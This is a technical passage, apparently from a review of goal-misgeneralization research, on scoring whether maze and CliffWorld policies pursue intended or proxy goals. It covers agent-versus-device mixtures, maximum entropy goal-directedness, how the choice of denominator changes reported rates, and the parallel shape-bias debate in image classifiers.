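Suppose a mouse in Maze I makes six moves in a row that are each the only optimal move towards the corner and the wrong move for the cheese. Under the standard definition of ε-greedy, the agent picks uniformly among all four actions with probability ε, so its random pick can also be the optimal one. Each optimal move then has probability 1 − 3ε/4, and each particular wrong move has probability ε/4. Averaging over ε gives

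$$p(\tau\mid\text{corner})=\int_0^1\left(1-\tfrac{3}{4}\varepsilon\right)^6 d\varepsilon\approx 0.1905,\qquad p(\tau\mid\text{cheese})=\int_0^1\left(\tfrac{\varepsilon}{4}\right)^6 d\varepsilon=\frac{1}{28{,}672}.$$

The six moves are therefore about 5,461 times as likely under the corner goal as under the cheese goal. If the two goals started out equally likely, the posterior probability of the corner goal is 99.98%. Uniformly random movement would produce these moves with probability 1/4⁶ = 1/4,096, so they are about 780 times as likely under the corner goal as under random movement. They are less likely under the cheese goal than under random movement because most values of ε make six straight mistakes very unlikely.

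With Orseau and colleagues' version of ε-greedy, in which a random pick is never optimal, the ratios are 729 to 1 and 585 to 1 instead. The conclusion is the same, but this small modelling choice changes the first ratio by a factor of seven.

Earlier moves also matter, even those on the shared part of the route. Suppose the mouse first makes 11 moves that are optimal for both goals. These moves don't favour either goal by themselves, but they show that the mouse rarely makes mistakes, which makes six mistakes in a row less likely. With Orseau and colleagues' formula, the ratio rises from 729 to about 9 million. That ratio is far too high for a real policy, because the formula treats every mistake as independent. A mouse that wants the cheese but perceives one open passage as a wall could make all six wrong moves because of that one error.

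### Which goals and which devices

The agent mixture has to predict the mouse's moves better than the device mixture does, not just better than random movement. Suppose the six moves all go right along a corridor that ends at the corner, and the mouse was already moving right. The rule "if the way ahead is clear, keep going" predicts them well, and Orseau and colleagues' device mixture gives them a probability of 1/84. Their formula gives the moves a probability of 1/7 under the corner goal, but the prior divides this by the number of candidate goals. The same six moves therefore favour the agent mixture by about 6 to 1 if the experimenter lists only the corner and the cheese as goals, but favour the device mixture by about 30 to 1 if the experimenter lists 400 squares.

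Routes with many turns are less sensitive to this, since a device that observes only one square predicts them poorly. But a simple device can imitate the CoinRun proxy goal, "move right". The rule "run right and jump when something is in the way" might predict a CoinRun policy better than any goal would. The formal definition would then exclude the best-known example of goal misgeneralization.

A long list of goals can also make a stuck policy look like an agent. Suppose a mouse pushes against the same wall for 50 steps. If every square is a candidate goal, one candidate is the square where the mouse is stuck, and pushing against the wall is an optimal way to stay there. With 400 squares and no other wall next to the mouse, the agent mixture gives this trajectory a probability of about 1/20,400 and the device mixture gives it 1/23,426. The two probabilities are nearly equal, although most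 people would call this a capability failure. Listing only the cheese and the corner as goals fixes the problem, because pushing against a wall doesn't help the mouse reach either.

The result can also depend on whether the list includes agents that switch goals. In one of Orseau and colleagues' trajectories, the triangle heads for one balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to another. The negative log-probability is 64.5 for the device mixture and 92.1 for agents with a single fixed goal, so the method strongly favours a device. When agents may change goals, the agent figure falls to 30.3, and the method strongly favours an agent. This matters for maze policies because Mini and colleagues concluded that their network pursues several goals depending on the context.

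Enlarging the class of devices can create the opposite problem, because some devices will then behave just as an agent would. For example, a table listing the best move towards the corner from every square would produce the same paths as a goal of reaching the corner. The devices in the gridworld test see only the square ahead and can't represent this table, which is partly why the agent hypothesis wins so easily there. If the devices include all possible programs, some of them simulate agents, so only the prior can favour the agent hypothesis. Orseau and colleagues suggest giving less weight to programs that take longer to run. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) avoids choosing a class of devices by comparing each goal with uniformly random behaviour.

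*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) shows that a general preference for simple explanations can't settle the priors. Any behaviour can be split into a goal and a way of pursuing it, and some absurd splits are nearly as simple as the simplest possible one. The ε-greedy model avoids this problem by fixing the way of pursuing the goal in advance, but this requires assuming that mistakes are random.

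*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that any measurement of agency depends on commitments of this kind. One of its examples is a reward function that is zero everywhere, which is consistent with all behaviour because every action is optimal. That goal causes no problem here, since a goal that permits everything predicts no better than chance. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) similarly concludes that such scores measure the fit between a formal model and a system rather than an objective property of the system.

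Some results hold under almost any reasonable choice, so the method isn't arbitrary. The in-distribution trajectory's gap of 15.1 corresponds to odds of more than 3 million to 1. An observer who was initially 95% sure that the capability failure was an agent would still be 58% sure, but one who was 95% sure that the misgeneralizing trajectory was a device would become almost certain that it was an agent. Experimenters can check how much their own result depends on these choices by repeating the calculation with a different list of goals and a different class of devices.

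### Larger environments

Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define and that the computation quickly becomes intractable in large, complex environments. Computing the agent mixture requires the optimal actions for every candidate goal. A shortest-path algorithm finds these almost instantly in a gridworld, but in CoinRun the experimenter would have to train a policy for each goal. Langosco and colleagues' training runs took about 30 GPU hours each, so one run for each of 400 goals would take 12,000 GPU hours and produce only one example of how an agent with each goal might behave.

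The mazes are much easier because the experimenter knows the layout and can compute optimal moves without using the pixels. Applying the method to trained maze policies therefore looks feasible, especially with a short list of goals. This would be a more useful test than constructing more trajectories.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, try to make a related comparison with less computation. They sample some policies completely at random and others by drawing a random reward function and finding a near-optimal policy for it. A policy's score is how many times more likely the second process is to produce it than the first. They estimate this ratio by training a classifier to tell the two groups apart, which avoids summing over goals. Their first tests used 10,000 random environments with only 10 states and four actions each, and one of the most predictive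 features was whether the policy chose actions that left it in the same state. The method may scale better, but it measures goal-directedness in general and doesn't show whether a policy is pursuing the cheese or the corner.

### Low reward and mixed competence

The other half of the definition, low test reward, has no threshold. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues formally define goal-directedness but not low reward. It also reviews several reference values that could set the threshold, and these can disagree. A mouse that always walks to the corner got the cheese in about 48% of Peli's mazes. That is low compared with an optimal policy, which would get it every time, but probably high compared with a mouse that moves at random. No policy can do badly compared with having no mouse in the maze, which earns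 nothing. The accidental success rate seems the best reference for these experiments, because a reward close to it suggests that the policy is ignoring the intended goal.

The phrase "on average" is also ambiguous when a policy is competent in only some levels. Suppose a policy goes efficiently to the wrong square in 15 of 100 levels and moves at random in the other 85. If the log-probabilities match those in the gridworld test, each of the 15 favours the agent mixture by 15.9 and each of the 85 favours the device mixture by about 2.6. The average log-ratio slightly favours an agent, so the policy would count as misgeneralizing, but the average P(agent) over the same levels is only 0.21.

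The average log-ratio can also favour a device when the policy competently pursued the wrong goal in most levels. If a policy goes efficiently to the wrong square in 60 levels but follows walls in the other 40, each of the 40 could favour the device mixture by about 25, as Orseau and colleagues' wall-following trajectory did, and together they would outweigh the other 60. It's better to compute P(agent) and the posterior over goals for each episode and report how many episodes fall into each category.

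## Scoring each candidate goal by maximum entropy goal-directedness

Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), proposed by MacDermott and colleagues, scores each candidate goal separately by how much better that goal predicts a policy's actions than random guessing does. MEG needs no prior over goals, so adding a goal leaves the other scores unchanged, whereas adding one to the agent mixture dilutes them.

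### How the score works

A goal doesn't predict actions by itself, because agents can pursue it with different degrees of skill. MEG therefore considers every degree of skill. For a goal written as a utility function U, the calculation has three steps:

1. For each average utility that some policy could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it. This policy assumes nothing about the agent except how well it does.
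2. Among these policies, choose the one that best predicts the observed actions, meaning that it gives them the highest average log-probability.
3. Subtract the average log-probability that uniform guessing gives them.

In symbols,

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_U^{\text{maxent}}}\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D\mid \mathbf{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right].$$

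Here π is the observed policy, $\Pi_U^{\text{maxent}}$ is the set of policies from step 1, D is a decision, $\mathbf{Pa}_D$ is what the agent knows when it makes the decision, and |dom(D)| is the number of available actions. A uniformly random policy scores 0, the lowest possible score, for every goal.

MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse that makes one move, left or right. The cheese is equally likely to be on either side, and the mouse knows which side it is on. The mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. With a utility of +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, the mouse's average utility is 0.6. The most random policy with this average also goes to the cheese 80% of the time, and it predicts the mouse's moves with an average log-probability of 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random gives ln ½ = −0.69. The MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse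 that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two actions.

For longer tasks, MacDermott and colleagues give an algorithm that works in Markov decision processes, which are environments where the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. The most random policies there choose each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where β is a number that represents skill. A β of zero gives random movement, a large β gives nearly optimal play, and a negative β gives a policy that tends to fail at the goal. Q is the value of an action, allowing for randomness in later choices:

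$$Q_t(a\mid s)=\mathbb{E}\left[U_t+\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q_{t+1}(a'\mid s')}\right].$$

The algorithm starts with some value of β and computes Q backwards from the last step. It then compares the average utility of the resulting model with that of the observed policy. It raises β if the observed policy does better and lowers β if the observed policy does worse, repeating the process until the two averages match. The search can't settle on the wrong value, because predictive accuracy has only one peak as β varies.

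Fitting β also makes the score independent of the units of reward. With β fixed at 1, doubling the reward for cheese would make a perfect mouse look more goal-directed, since the average log-probability of its moves would rise from −0.13 to −0.018. With MEG, the fitted β halves and the score stays the same. This is useful when the rewards for the intended and proxy goals have different scales, as they do for chests and keys.

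### Two goals for one mouse

If a mouse goes right 90% of the time, wherever the cheese is, the best model for the goal "go right" also goes right 90% of the time, and the MEG is 0.69 − 0.33 = 0.37 after rounding. If the cheese is on each side half the time, the mouse gets it in 50% of levels. No value of β then predicts the mouse's moves better than guessing, so its MEG for the cheese is 0. The two scores correctly identify the proxy goal, "go right", as the one the mouse pursues.

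But suppose the experimenter uses only distinguishing levels, with the cheese always on the left. The mouse then gets the cheese 10% of the time. A model with a negative β can match this by avoiding the cheese 90% of the time, so the cheese also scores 0.37. MEG gives any goal and its exact opposite the same score because it measures how unlikely the policy's performance is to be an accident, and consistent failure is as unlikely to be an accident as consistent success.

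In a footnote, MacDermott and colleagues suggest a signed version of the score, which is negative if the policy achieves less utility than random behaviour. The table shows both versions for the same mouse.

| Levels with cheese on the left | Mouse gets cheese | MEG, "go right" | MEG, cheese | Signed MEG, cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.37 | 0 | 0 |
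| 75% | 30% | 0.37 | 0.08 | −0.08 |
| 100% | 10% | 0.37 | 0.37 | −0.37 |

The best choice is to mix the levels and report the sign. The signed version takes almost no extra work, but it can't replace a mix of levels. When the cheese is always on the left, "go right" and "avoid the cheese" require the same move, so both have a signed score of 0.37. In the even mix, "go right" still scores 0.37, but "avoid the cheese" drops to 0.

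### From one move to a maze

In a maze, MEG can be surprisingly simple. Take a single level with no random element, a fixed number of moves, and a utility of 1 for reaching the goal at any point and 0 otherwise. Let c be how often the policy reaches the goal and r how often a uniformly random mouse does. The most random policy with success rate c makes each successful route c/r times as likely as random movement would, and each unsuccessful route (1 − c)/(1 − r) times as likely. So

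$$\mathrm{MEG}=c\ln\frac{c}{r}+(1-c)\ln\frac{1-c}{1-r}.$$

With c = 0.8 and r = 0.5, this gives the 0.19 from the first example. For a maze, suppose that a random mouse reaches the cheese in 5% of episodes and the corner in 1%. Here are the signed scores for four invented policies:

| Policy | Cheese | Corner |
|---|---|---|
| Always reaches the cheese, never the corner | 3.00 | −0.01 |
| Always reaches the corner, never the cheese | −0.05 | 4.61 |
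| Reaches only the cheese in half the episodes, only the corner in the rest | 0.83 | 1.61 |
| Always gets stuck | −0.05 | −0.01 |

The stuck policy scores close to zero for both goals, so MEG clearly separates it from a policy that heads for the corner. Avoidance is also less of a problem here than in the one-move example, because a random mouse rarely finds the cheese and missing it is therefore little evidence of avoiding it.

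The third policy reaches the cheese and the corner equally often, but its MEG score for the corner is almost twice as high because the corner is harder to reach by accident. MEG scores therefore don't measure how often a policy reaches one goal relative to another. Dividing each score by the highest possible score for that goal gives 28% for the cheese and 35% for the corner, which are closer but still not equal.

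With this utility function, the route also doesn't affect the MEG score. A mouse that walks straight to the corner and one that gets there after a long detour have the same c, and therefore the same score. To reward efficiency, the experimenter has to include it in the goal, for example by giving later arrivals less utility. Otherwise, MEG essentially counts outcomes and corrects for how easy the goal is.

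### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid in which the agent starts at the top left and has to reach the top right. A cliff runs along the top row between these corners, and wind pushes the agent up an extra square on 30% of moves. The agent gets +10 for being on the goal square, −10 for a cliff square and −1 anywhere else.

In the first experiment, MacDermott and colleagues varied how well ε-greedy policies played by raising ε, the chance of a random action, from 0.1 to 0.9. They scored each policy's goal-directedness toward the environment's own reward ("known utility") and toward the best-fitting goal that a search could find ("unknown utility").

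| ε | Known utility | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores fall towards zero as the policy becomes more random, as they should. The other experiment kept the policies optimal and made the task easier by enlarging the goal region from one square to four.

| Goal squares | Known utility | Unknown utility |
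|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The known-utility score roughly halves, although it rises slightly at the last step. MacDermott and colleagues explain that more policies do well when the goal is easy, so doing well is weaker evidence of pursuing it. A policy that pursues an easy goal perfectly can therefore still get a low score.

The two experiments together show that occasional random actions can sharply lower a policy's MEG score. An optimal policy for the one-square goal scores 37.8, but a policy that acts at random only a tenth of the time scores 2.4. This is probably because MEG's models rarely make serious mistakes, while an ε-greedy policy's random actions are as likely to step off a cliff as to waste a move. To allow for some falls, the fitted model has to be much less skilled everywhere. A trained policy that makes serious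 mistakes in only a few situations could similarly lose most of its score.

### Searching for an unlisted goal

The unknown-utility version learns a utility function from the observed policy, so the experimenter doesn't have to name a goal. In CliffWorld, a neural network with one hidden layer of 256 units assigns a utility to every state, and the algorithm adjusts the network's weights along with β. The algorithm raises the utility of states that the observed policy visits more often than the current model does, and lowers the utility of states that the policy visits less often. The final score is for the utility function that best predicts the policy.

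The fitted function can reveal a goal that nobody had listed. In CliffWorld with four goal squares, all four give the same reward, but the optimal policy heads for the nearest ones. A goal covering only those squares is harder to satisfy by accident, so the unknown-utility score (35.4) is higher than the known-utility score (18.9). In a maze experiment, a mouse that kept going to one dead end would score near zero for both the cheese and the corner but high for some function of its position. A map of the fitted utilities should show a peak at the dead end.

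But a gap between the two scores doesn't prove that an unlisted goal exists. The ε = 0.1 policy scores 26.1 with unknown utility and 2.4 with known utility, even though MacDermott and colleagues built it to pursue the environment's reward. The network can presumably find a utility function under which the policy's mistakes matter little. It's sensible to measure the same gap in non-distinguishing levels, where the intended goal explains the policy's behaviour well, and to look for an unlisted goal only if the gap is much larger in the test levels.

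The search gives only a lower bound because predictive accuracy can have many peaks as the network's weights vary, and the algorithm may stop at a low one. This happened in the one-square row, where the search reached only 34.3 on average even though the environment's reward, which is itself a function of the state, scores 37.8. A high score is therefore good evidence that some goal predicts the behaviour. An experimenter can't conclude from a low score that the "neither" episodes are capability failures, because the search may just have failed.

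The bound also applies to the policy itself, not to a small sample of recorded episodes. A flexible network can fit chance patterns in such a sample, which makes the score too high. Fitting the utility function on half of the levels and scoring it on the other half would guard against this.

### A ratio of likelihoods

The likelihood ratio that Xu and Rivera estimate, which compares policies for random rewards with completely random policies, doesn't require a named goal either. If a fair coin decides which of the two processes generates a policy π₀, and their classifier gives probability p that it came from a reward function, then Bayes' rule gives

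$$G(\pi_0)=\frac{P(\pi_0\mid\text{random reward})}{P(\pi_0\mid\text{random policy})}=\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A classifier output of 0.9 therefore gives a score of 9, and a score of 1 favours neither method. Another version uses sparse reward functions, which reward only a few states or transitions. Xu and Rivera use sparsity as a stand-in for simplicity and expect policies for sparse rewards to look further ahead.

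Xu and Rivera tested this in Taxi, a simple 500-state game in which a policy picks up a passenger and drops them off. They trained 50 policies on dense random rewards and 50 on sparse ones, and the classifiers learned to tell the two groups apart. But the classifiers failed a more important test. When Xu and Rivera changed 70 to 80 of a policy's actions so that it got stuck in loops, its score stayed about the same. They concluded that the classifiers were probably detecting something else, such as how often a policy stays in the same state. Replacing many of a policy's stay-put actions with moves even raised its score.

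This makes the method hard to use for scoring goal misgeneralization, where a broken policy has to score lower than a competent one. The score also doesn't identify the policy's goal. To adapt the method for that, an experimenter could train one group of policies to reach the cheese and another to reach the corner, and have the classifier separate the groups. The classifier's odds would estimate how much a policy's behaviour favours one goal over the other, though this would require many training runs.

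Xu and Rivera also fine-tuned copies of the language model LLaMA-2-7B on either every token or a few random ones, and applied the idea to the copies' internal activations. The classifiers could distinguish these copies on a dataset they hadn't seen. This is evidence about how a model was trained, but it falls well short of showing whether the model has a goal.

### Which variables and how much skill

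Every MEG score depends on the variables in the utility function. If the function can refer to the policy's own actions, any deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because its goal could be to take exactly those actions. In the one-move example, "go right" is close to being such a goal, so the score of 0.37 may reflect only a habit. In CoinRun, it would be better to define the goal by the character's position than by which button the policy presses. A policy may also pursue something that the experimenter left out, as the mouse in Keys and Chests seems to do with its inventory display. Its score for every listed goal would then be misleadingly low.

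A policy's final goal doesn't always get the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a set of variables carries all of a policy's influence on some outcome, the policy scores at least as high for those variables as for the outcome. For example, the positions of the mouse and the cheese carry all of the mouse's influence on whether it gets the cheese. So even a mouse that cares only about cheese scores at least as high for some function of those positions as for getting the cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that behaviour may not distinguish a goal from a more detailed version of it, such as eating the cheese and eating it right away, so it's best to compare candidate goals with a similar level of detail.

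MEG also doesn't separate a weak goal from a lack of skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, make this criticism of several earlier measures, including MEG, which one of them helped to develop. They propose dividing by what the agent could have achieved:

$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\max_{\pi_c}\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_c}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]},$$

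where the maximum covers only policies with the agent's level of capability. This has the same form as the correction for accidental successes. If the mouse that gets the cheese 80% of the time can smell which side it is on only 80% of the time, its GD is (0.8 − 0.5)/(0.8 − 0.5) = 1, although its MEG is just 0.19. Worse-than-random performance gives a negative GD, so avoidance isn't mistaken for pursuit. The difficulty is that someone has to measure the capability separately, and a mistake there carries over into the score. A GD above 1 would reveal that the estimate was too low.

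### Changing the levels

MEG averages over the states a policy visits. MacDermott and colleagues point out that two policies that differ only in their first move can therefore get very different scores if that move leads them to spend their time in different places. In a maze, a different turn at an early fork could have this effect. Starting the mouse from many squares would reduce the problem.

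They also suggest that telling true goals from spurious ones may require interventions (deliberate changes to the environment). A spurious goal may predict the policy's behaviour only because it usually coincides with the true goal, which should keep predicting that behaviour after such a change. They leave this extension to future work.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show why passive observation may not be enough. In one of their examples, an AI system chooses between two treatments, and two different models of the disease fit all the available data equally well. If a second drug holds the patient's blood pressure at a set level, the better treatment depends on which model is correct. An observer who doesn't know which model the system has learned can't predict its choice. Data from the original environment can sometimes rule out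 decisions, but here it rules out neither treatment. As Friedl and colleagues note, this analysis takes the system's goal as given. In goal misgeneralization, the goal is uncertain too, which makes prediction harder.

Moving the cheese away from the corner is already an intervention, so part of the proposed extension is computing MEG in the usual test levels. The rest requires changing other features one at a time. If a blue wall always stood on the right, the mouse from the earlier example would score 0.37 for both "go right" and "go to the blue wall", however often the cheese moved. Putting the wall on a random side would leave the score for "go right" at 0.37 and reduce the score for "go to the blue wall" to 0. A table with a row for each change and a column for each goal would show which goals keep their scores.

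### Use on trained policies

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have computed MEG for trained policies that misgeneralize. Brown and Young use outcome counts and Elo scores, while Abdel Sadek and colleagues compare returns under the intended and proxy goals. Arghal and colleagues discuss MEG as related work but evaluate their agent by its accuracy and its divergence from an optimal policy. The evidence for MEG therefore comes mainly from proofs and from policies that MacDermott and colleagues constructed in CliffWorld, so it's unclear how well the score works when a trained network makes mistakes.

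Computational difficulty explains only part of this gap. MEG requires running other policies in the environment as well as observing the trained one, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that the calculation may be intractable when there are many possible states. But mazes are much easier than CoinRun, as with the agent mixture. A 25-by-25 maze has at most 625 squares the mouse can occupy, and the experimenter can compute exactly how often a random mouse would reach each one. The CliffWorld experiments, which needed a similar calculation for a 40-square grid, ran on a laptop.

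## How the choice of denominator changes the headline rate

Most studies of misgeneralizing policies count outcomes instead of computing goal-directedness scores. To turn the counts into a headline rate, the single percentage that readers remember, the experimenter has to decide which episodes to divide by. Let I, P and N be the numbers of episodes that a first-contact rule labels "intended", "proxy" and "neither", and call an episode decided if the policy reached either goal. Three rates are easy to confuse:

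| Rate | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy over all | P / (I + P + N) | How often does the policy reach the proxy goal? |
| Proxy over decided | P / (I + P) | When the policy reaches a goal, how often is it the proxy? |
| Non-intended over all | (P + N) / (I + P + N) | How often does the policy fail to do what the designer wanted? |

The first rate suits someone worried about the harm a policy could do by competently pursuing the wrong goal. The second suits someone studying what the policy learned to prefer, and the third suits someone deciding whether to use the policy.

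Published results don't all use the same denominator. Abdel Sadek and colleagues treat a low average return on distinguishing levels as goal misgeneralization, which is closest to the third rate because getting stuck also lowers the return. Langosco and colleagues describe their 89% for the yellow gem as a choice between two objects, which suggests the second rate. Brown and Young report three-way counts, from which a reader can compute any of the three rates.

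### A worked comparison

Suppose an experimenter trains some policies with method A and others with method B, which is intended to reduce goal misgeneralization. The experimenter runs 1,000 test episodes per method on the same distinguishing levels of Maze I. The counts in this example are invented.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | 180 | 150 |
| Proxy | 620 | 250 |
| Neither | 200 | 600 |
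| Proxy over all | 62% | 25% |
| Proxy over decided | 77.5% | 62.5% |
| Non-intended over all | 82% | 85% |

Method B reduces misgeneralization by more than half under the first rate and slightly under the second, but increases it slightly under the third. Compared with method A, it has 370 fewer proxy episodes, but also 30 fewer intended ones and 400 more scored as "neither".

Proxy over all can fall this way because it is the share of episodes that are decided multiplied by the proxy's share of those. For method A, that is 0.80 × 0.775 = 0.62, and for method B, 0.40 × 0.625 = 0.25. If method B had halved the decided share without changing the proxy's share of decided episodes, the rate would still have dropped to 31%. A method that taught the mouse to stand still would get 0%, the best possible rate, because no episodes would be decided.

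A training method could easily appear to reduce goal misgeneralization by accident, just by making policies less capable. A method that adds noise to the policy's actions, or trains too much on levels that are too hard, may produce policies that navigate badly and so reach the corner, the proxy goal, less often. In two of the training methods that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested, an adversary chooses levels where the policy falls far short of the best possible score. The more flexible of the two usually worked better, but in Keys and Chests, one version of it did worse on distinguishing levels than ordinary training, apparently because the adversary had poor estimates of the best possible score. They could see this because they measured the intended return. If they had counted only surplus keys, policies that got worse at collecting anything might have looked like an improvement.

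Proxy over decided is less easily distorted in this way. If a method breaks the policy in a random half of its episodes, I and P both halve and the ratio stays the same. The drop from 77.5% to 62.5% under method B may mean that the method shifted the policies' preferences and that the rest of the improvement was damage, but the ratio alone doesn't establish this.

That conclusion assumes that the damage doesn't depend on where the mouse was going. Suppose method B's policies have the same preferences as method A's but get lost more often on long routes, and the corner is usually farther away than the cheese. If they complete 83% of the trips to the cheese that method A's policies completed, but only 40% of the trips to the corner, they will produce method B's counts of about 150 intended and 250 proxy episodes without any change in preference. Accidental contacts could also explain some of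 the shift, since a policy that bumps into objects by chance will have a ratio closer to 50%.

The two rates over all episodes are the lower and upper bounds on the proxy's true share, assuming every mouse in the "neither" category was heading for either the cheese or the corner. The share would be P / (I + P + N) if all of them were heading for the cheese, and (P + N) / (I + P + N) if all of them were heading for the corner. This puts the true share between 62% and 82% for method A and between 25% and 85% for method B. Because the second range contains the first, the counts alone can't establish whether method B made the policies more or less inclined to go to the corner.

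The intended share seems to be the most important number for judging a claim that a method reduces goal misgeneralization. If it doesn't rise, the designer is no better off, unless getting stuck is much less harmful than pursuing the proxy. For example, a robot that freezes may be far safer than one that competently does the wrong thing. Someone who built method B for that reason could fairly report the drop from 62% to 25% if they called it a drop in proxy pursuit, not better generalization.

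### Leaving out unsolvable levels

Each of the three rates has a second version that counts only solvable levels, meaning those where the policy could have reached the intended goal and so had a real choice.

Suppose that walls seal off the cheese in 70 of the 1,000 levels, about the share in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' corner maze. In those levels, method A's policies reach the corner 45 times and method B's 18 times, and the other episodes end in "neither". Removing the 70 levels changes the rates as follows:

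| | A, all levels | A, solvable | B, all levels | B, solvable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy over all | 62% | 61.8% | 25% | 24.9% |
| Proxy over decided | 77.5% | 76.2% | 62.5% | 60.7% |
| Non-intended over all | 82% | 80.6% | 85% | 83.9% |

The differences are small here because both methods fail so often in the solvable levels. They are much larger for a good policy. A mouse that always gets the cheese when it can, and goes to the corner when it can't, has a proxy rate of 0% over solvable levels but 7% over all levels, because the level generator makes 7% of them unsolvable.

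Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave the unsolvable levels in and tell readers to treat the return of policies trained only on distinguishing levels as the highest they should expect. That works for comparing methods on one graph, but it doesn't give a rate comparable with another study's. Excluding the unsolvable levels is better when a shortest-path algorithm can identify them. In a game like CoinRun, where an experimenter might call a level unsolvable because every tested policy failed on it, the same levels have to be excluded for all methods. Otherwise, a weak method scores higher because its hardest levels were removed.

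### Shape bias in image classifiers

Researchers who study image classifiers have argued about a very similar ratio for years. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues made 1,280 images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They showed the images to people and to convolutional neural networks (CNNs), a common type of image classifier, trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs. Each answer was one of 16 categories. Shape bias is then

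$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{\text{shape answers}}{\text{shape answers}+\text{texture answers}},$$

and answers that match neither cue drop out. People had a shape bias of 95.9%. ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, had one of 22.1%.

The design closely matches a goal misgeneralization test. Shape and texture agree in ordinary photographs, as the cheese and the corner do in training, and the test images separate them. Researchers leave out 80 images in which shape and texture belong to the same category, which are equivalent to non-distinguishing levels. If shape is the intended cue, shape bias corresponds to 1 − (proxy / decided).

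Geirhos and colleagues plotted the decided share beside the ratio and noted that many of the images seemed hard for both people and networks to recognize. Later work mostly quotes the ratio. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) also reports the decided share, because any model could get a perfect shape bias by mislabelling every image it would otherwise have classified by texture. Likewise, a maze policy that headed for the corner but always failed before reaching it would have a proxy-over-decided rate of 0%.

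Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, show how far the ratio and the decided share can diverge. They kept the same trained ResNet-50 and changed only the test images. In the original images, texture covers both the object and the background, so they masked the background. They then shrank the object, which reduces the textured area faster than the length of the outline. The first two columns of figures come from the paper, and the last two follow by multiplication.

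| Test images | Shape bias | Either label | Shape label | Texture label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.4% | 65.8% | 14.1% | 51.7% |
| Background masked | 66.3% | 66.3% | 44.0% | 22.3% |
| Masked, object at 50% size | 87.7% | 57.1% | 50.1% | 7.0% |
| Masked, object at 25% size | 89.1% | 42.7% | 38.0% | 4.7% |

From the first row to the last, shape bias rises from 21.4% to 89.1%, while the share of images that get either label falls from 65.8% to 42.7%. Much of the rise is real, since masking the background triples the shape answers without reducing the share of images that get either label. But in the last step, when the object shrinks from half size to quarter size, shape bias goes up slightly even though the network gives the shape answer for 12 percentage points fewer images. The network has become worse at recognizing shapes, and the ratio rises only because its recognition of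 textures has declined proportionally more.

### Objections to the ratio and the proposed alternatives

In *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022) object that the ratio discards a large proportion of trials. They replace it with a test adapted from research on children. The network processes three images: an anchor, one that matches its shape and one that matches its texture. The network's choice is the match whose internal representation is more similar to the anchor's, so every trial produces a shape or texture choice.

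On the original images, ResNet-50's shape bias was 2% in this test, compared with about 20% under the old procedure. Fading the background to white raised the shape bias of every model. Several reached 70–80%, but ResNet-50 became slightly shape-biased only when the background was completely white. The discarded trials probably aren't the main reason for this change, because Tartaglini and colleagues also ran the old procedure on some of the models and found a very similar pattern.

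Forcing a decision on every trial can also make an untrained network appear to have a preference. In Tartaglini and colleagues' first experiment, a ResNet-50 with random weights scored as strongly shape-biased. They suspected that it was responding to overlapping pixels, and when they used unfamiliar shapes in random positions, its shape bias fell to about chance. A test with no "neither" category can't distinguish a preference from an accident of this kind, so it needs an untrained network as a control.

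Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They argue that a forced conflict measures which cue stands out more in the test image, while a network may depend on the other cue in ordinary photographs. They instead suppress one cue at a time and measure how much accuracy remains. To suppress texture, they blur fine detail. To suppress shape, they cut the image into a grid and shuffle the pieces, using smaller pieces to suppress local shape.

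| Accuracy retained after suppressing | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | 80% | 87% | 98% |
| Global shape | 83% | 94% | 97% |
| Local shape | 28% | 62% | 76% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network relies mainly on local shape and has no inherent texture bias. The experiment avoids the denominator problem, since every image has one correct answer. But the comparison between rows isn't quite fair, because by their measurements a nearly identical blur leaves about 52% of the texture in an image, while shuffling small pieces leaves only about 18% of the shape. A network that depended equally on both would probably lose more accuracy from the shuffling. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that suppression is incomplete and can introduce artefacts such as block edges.

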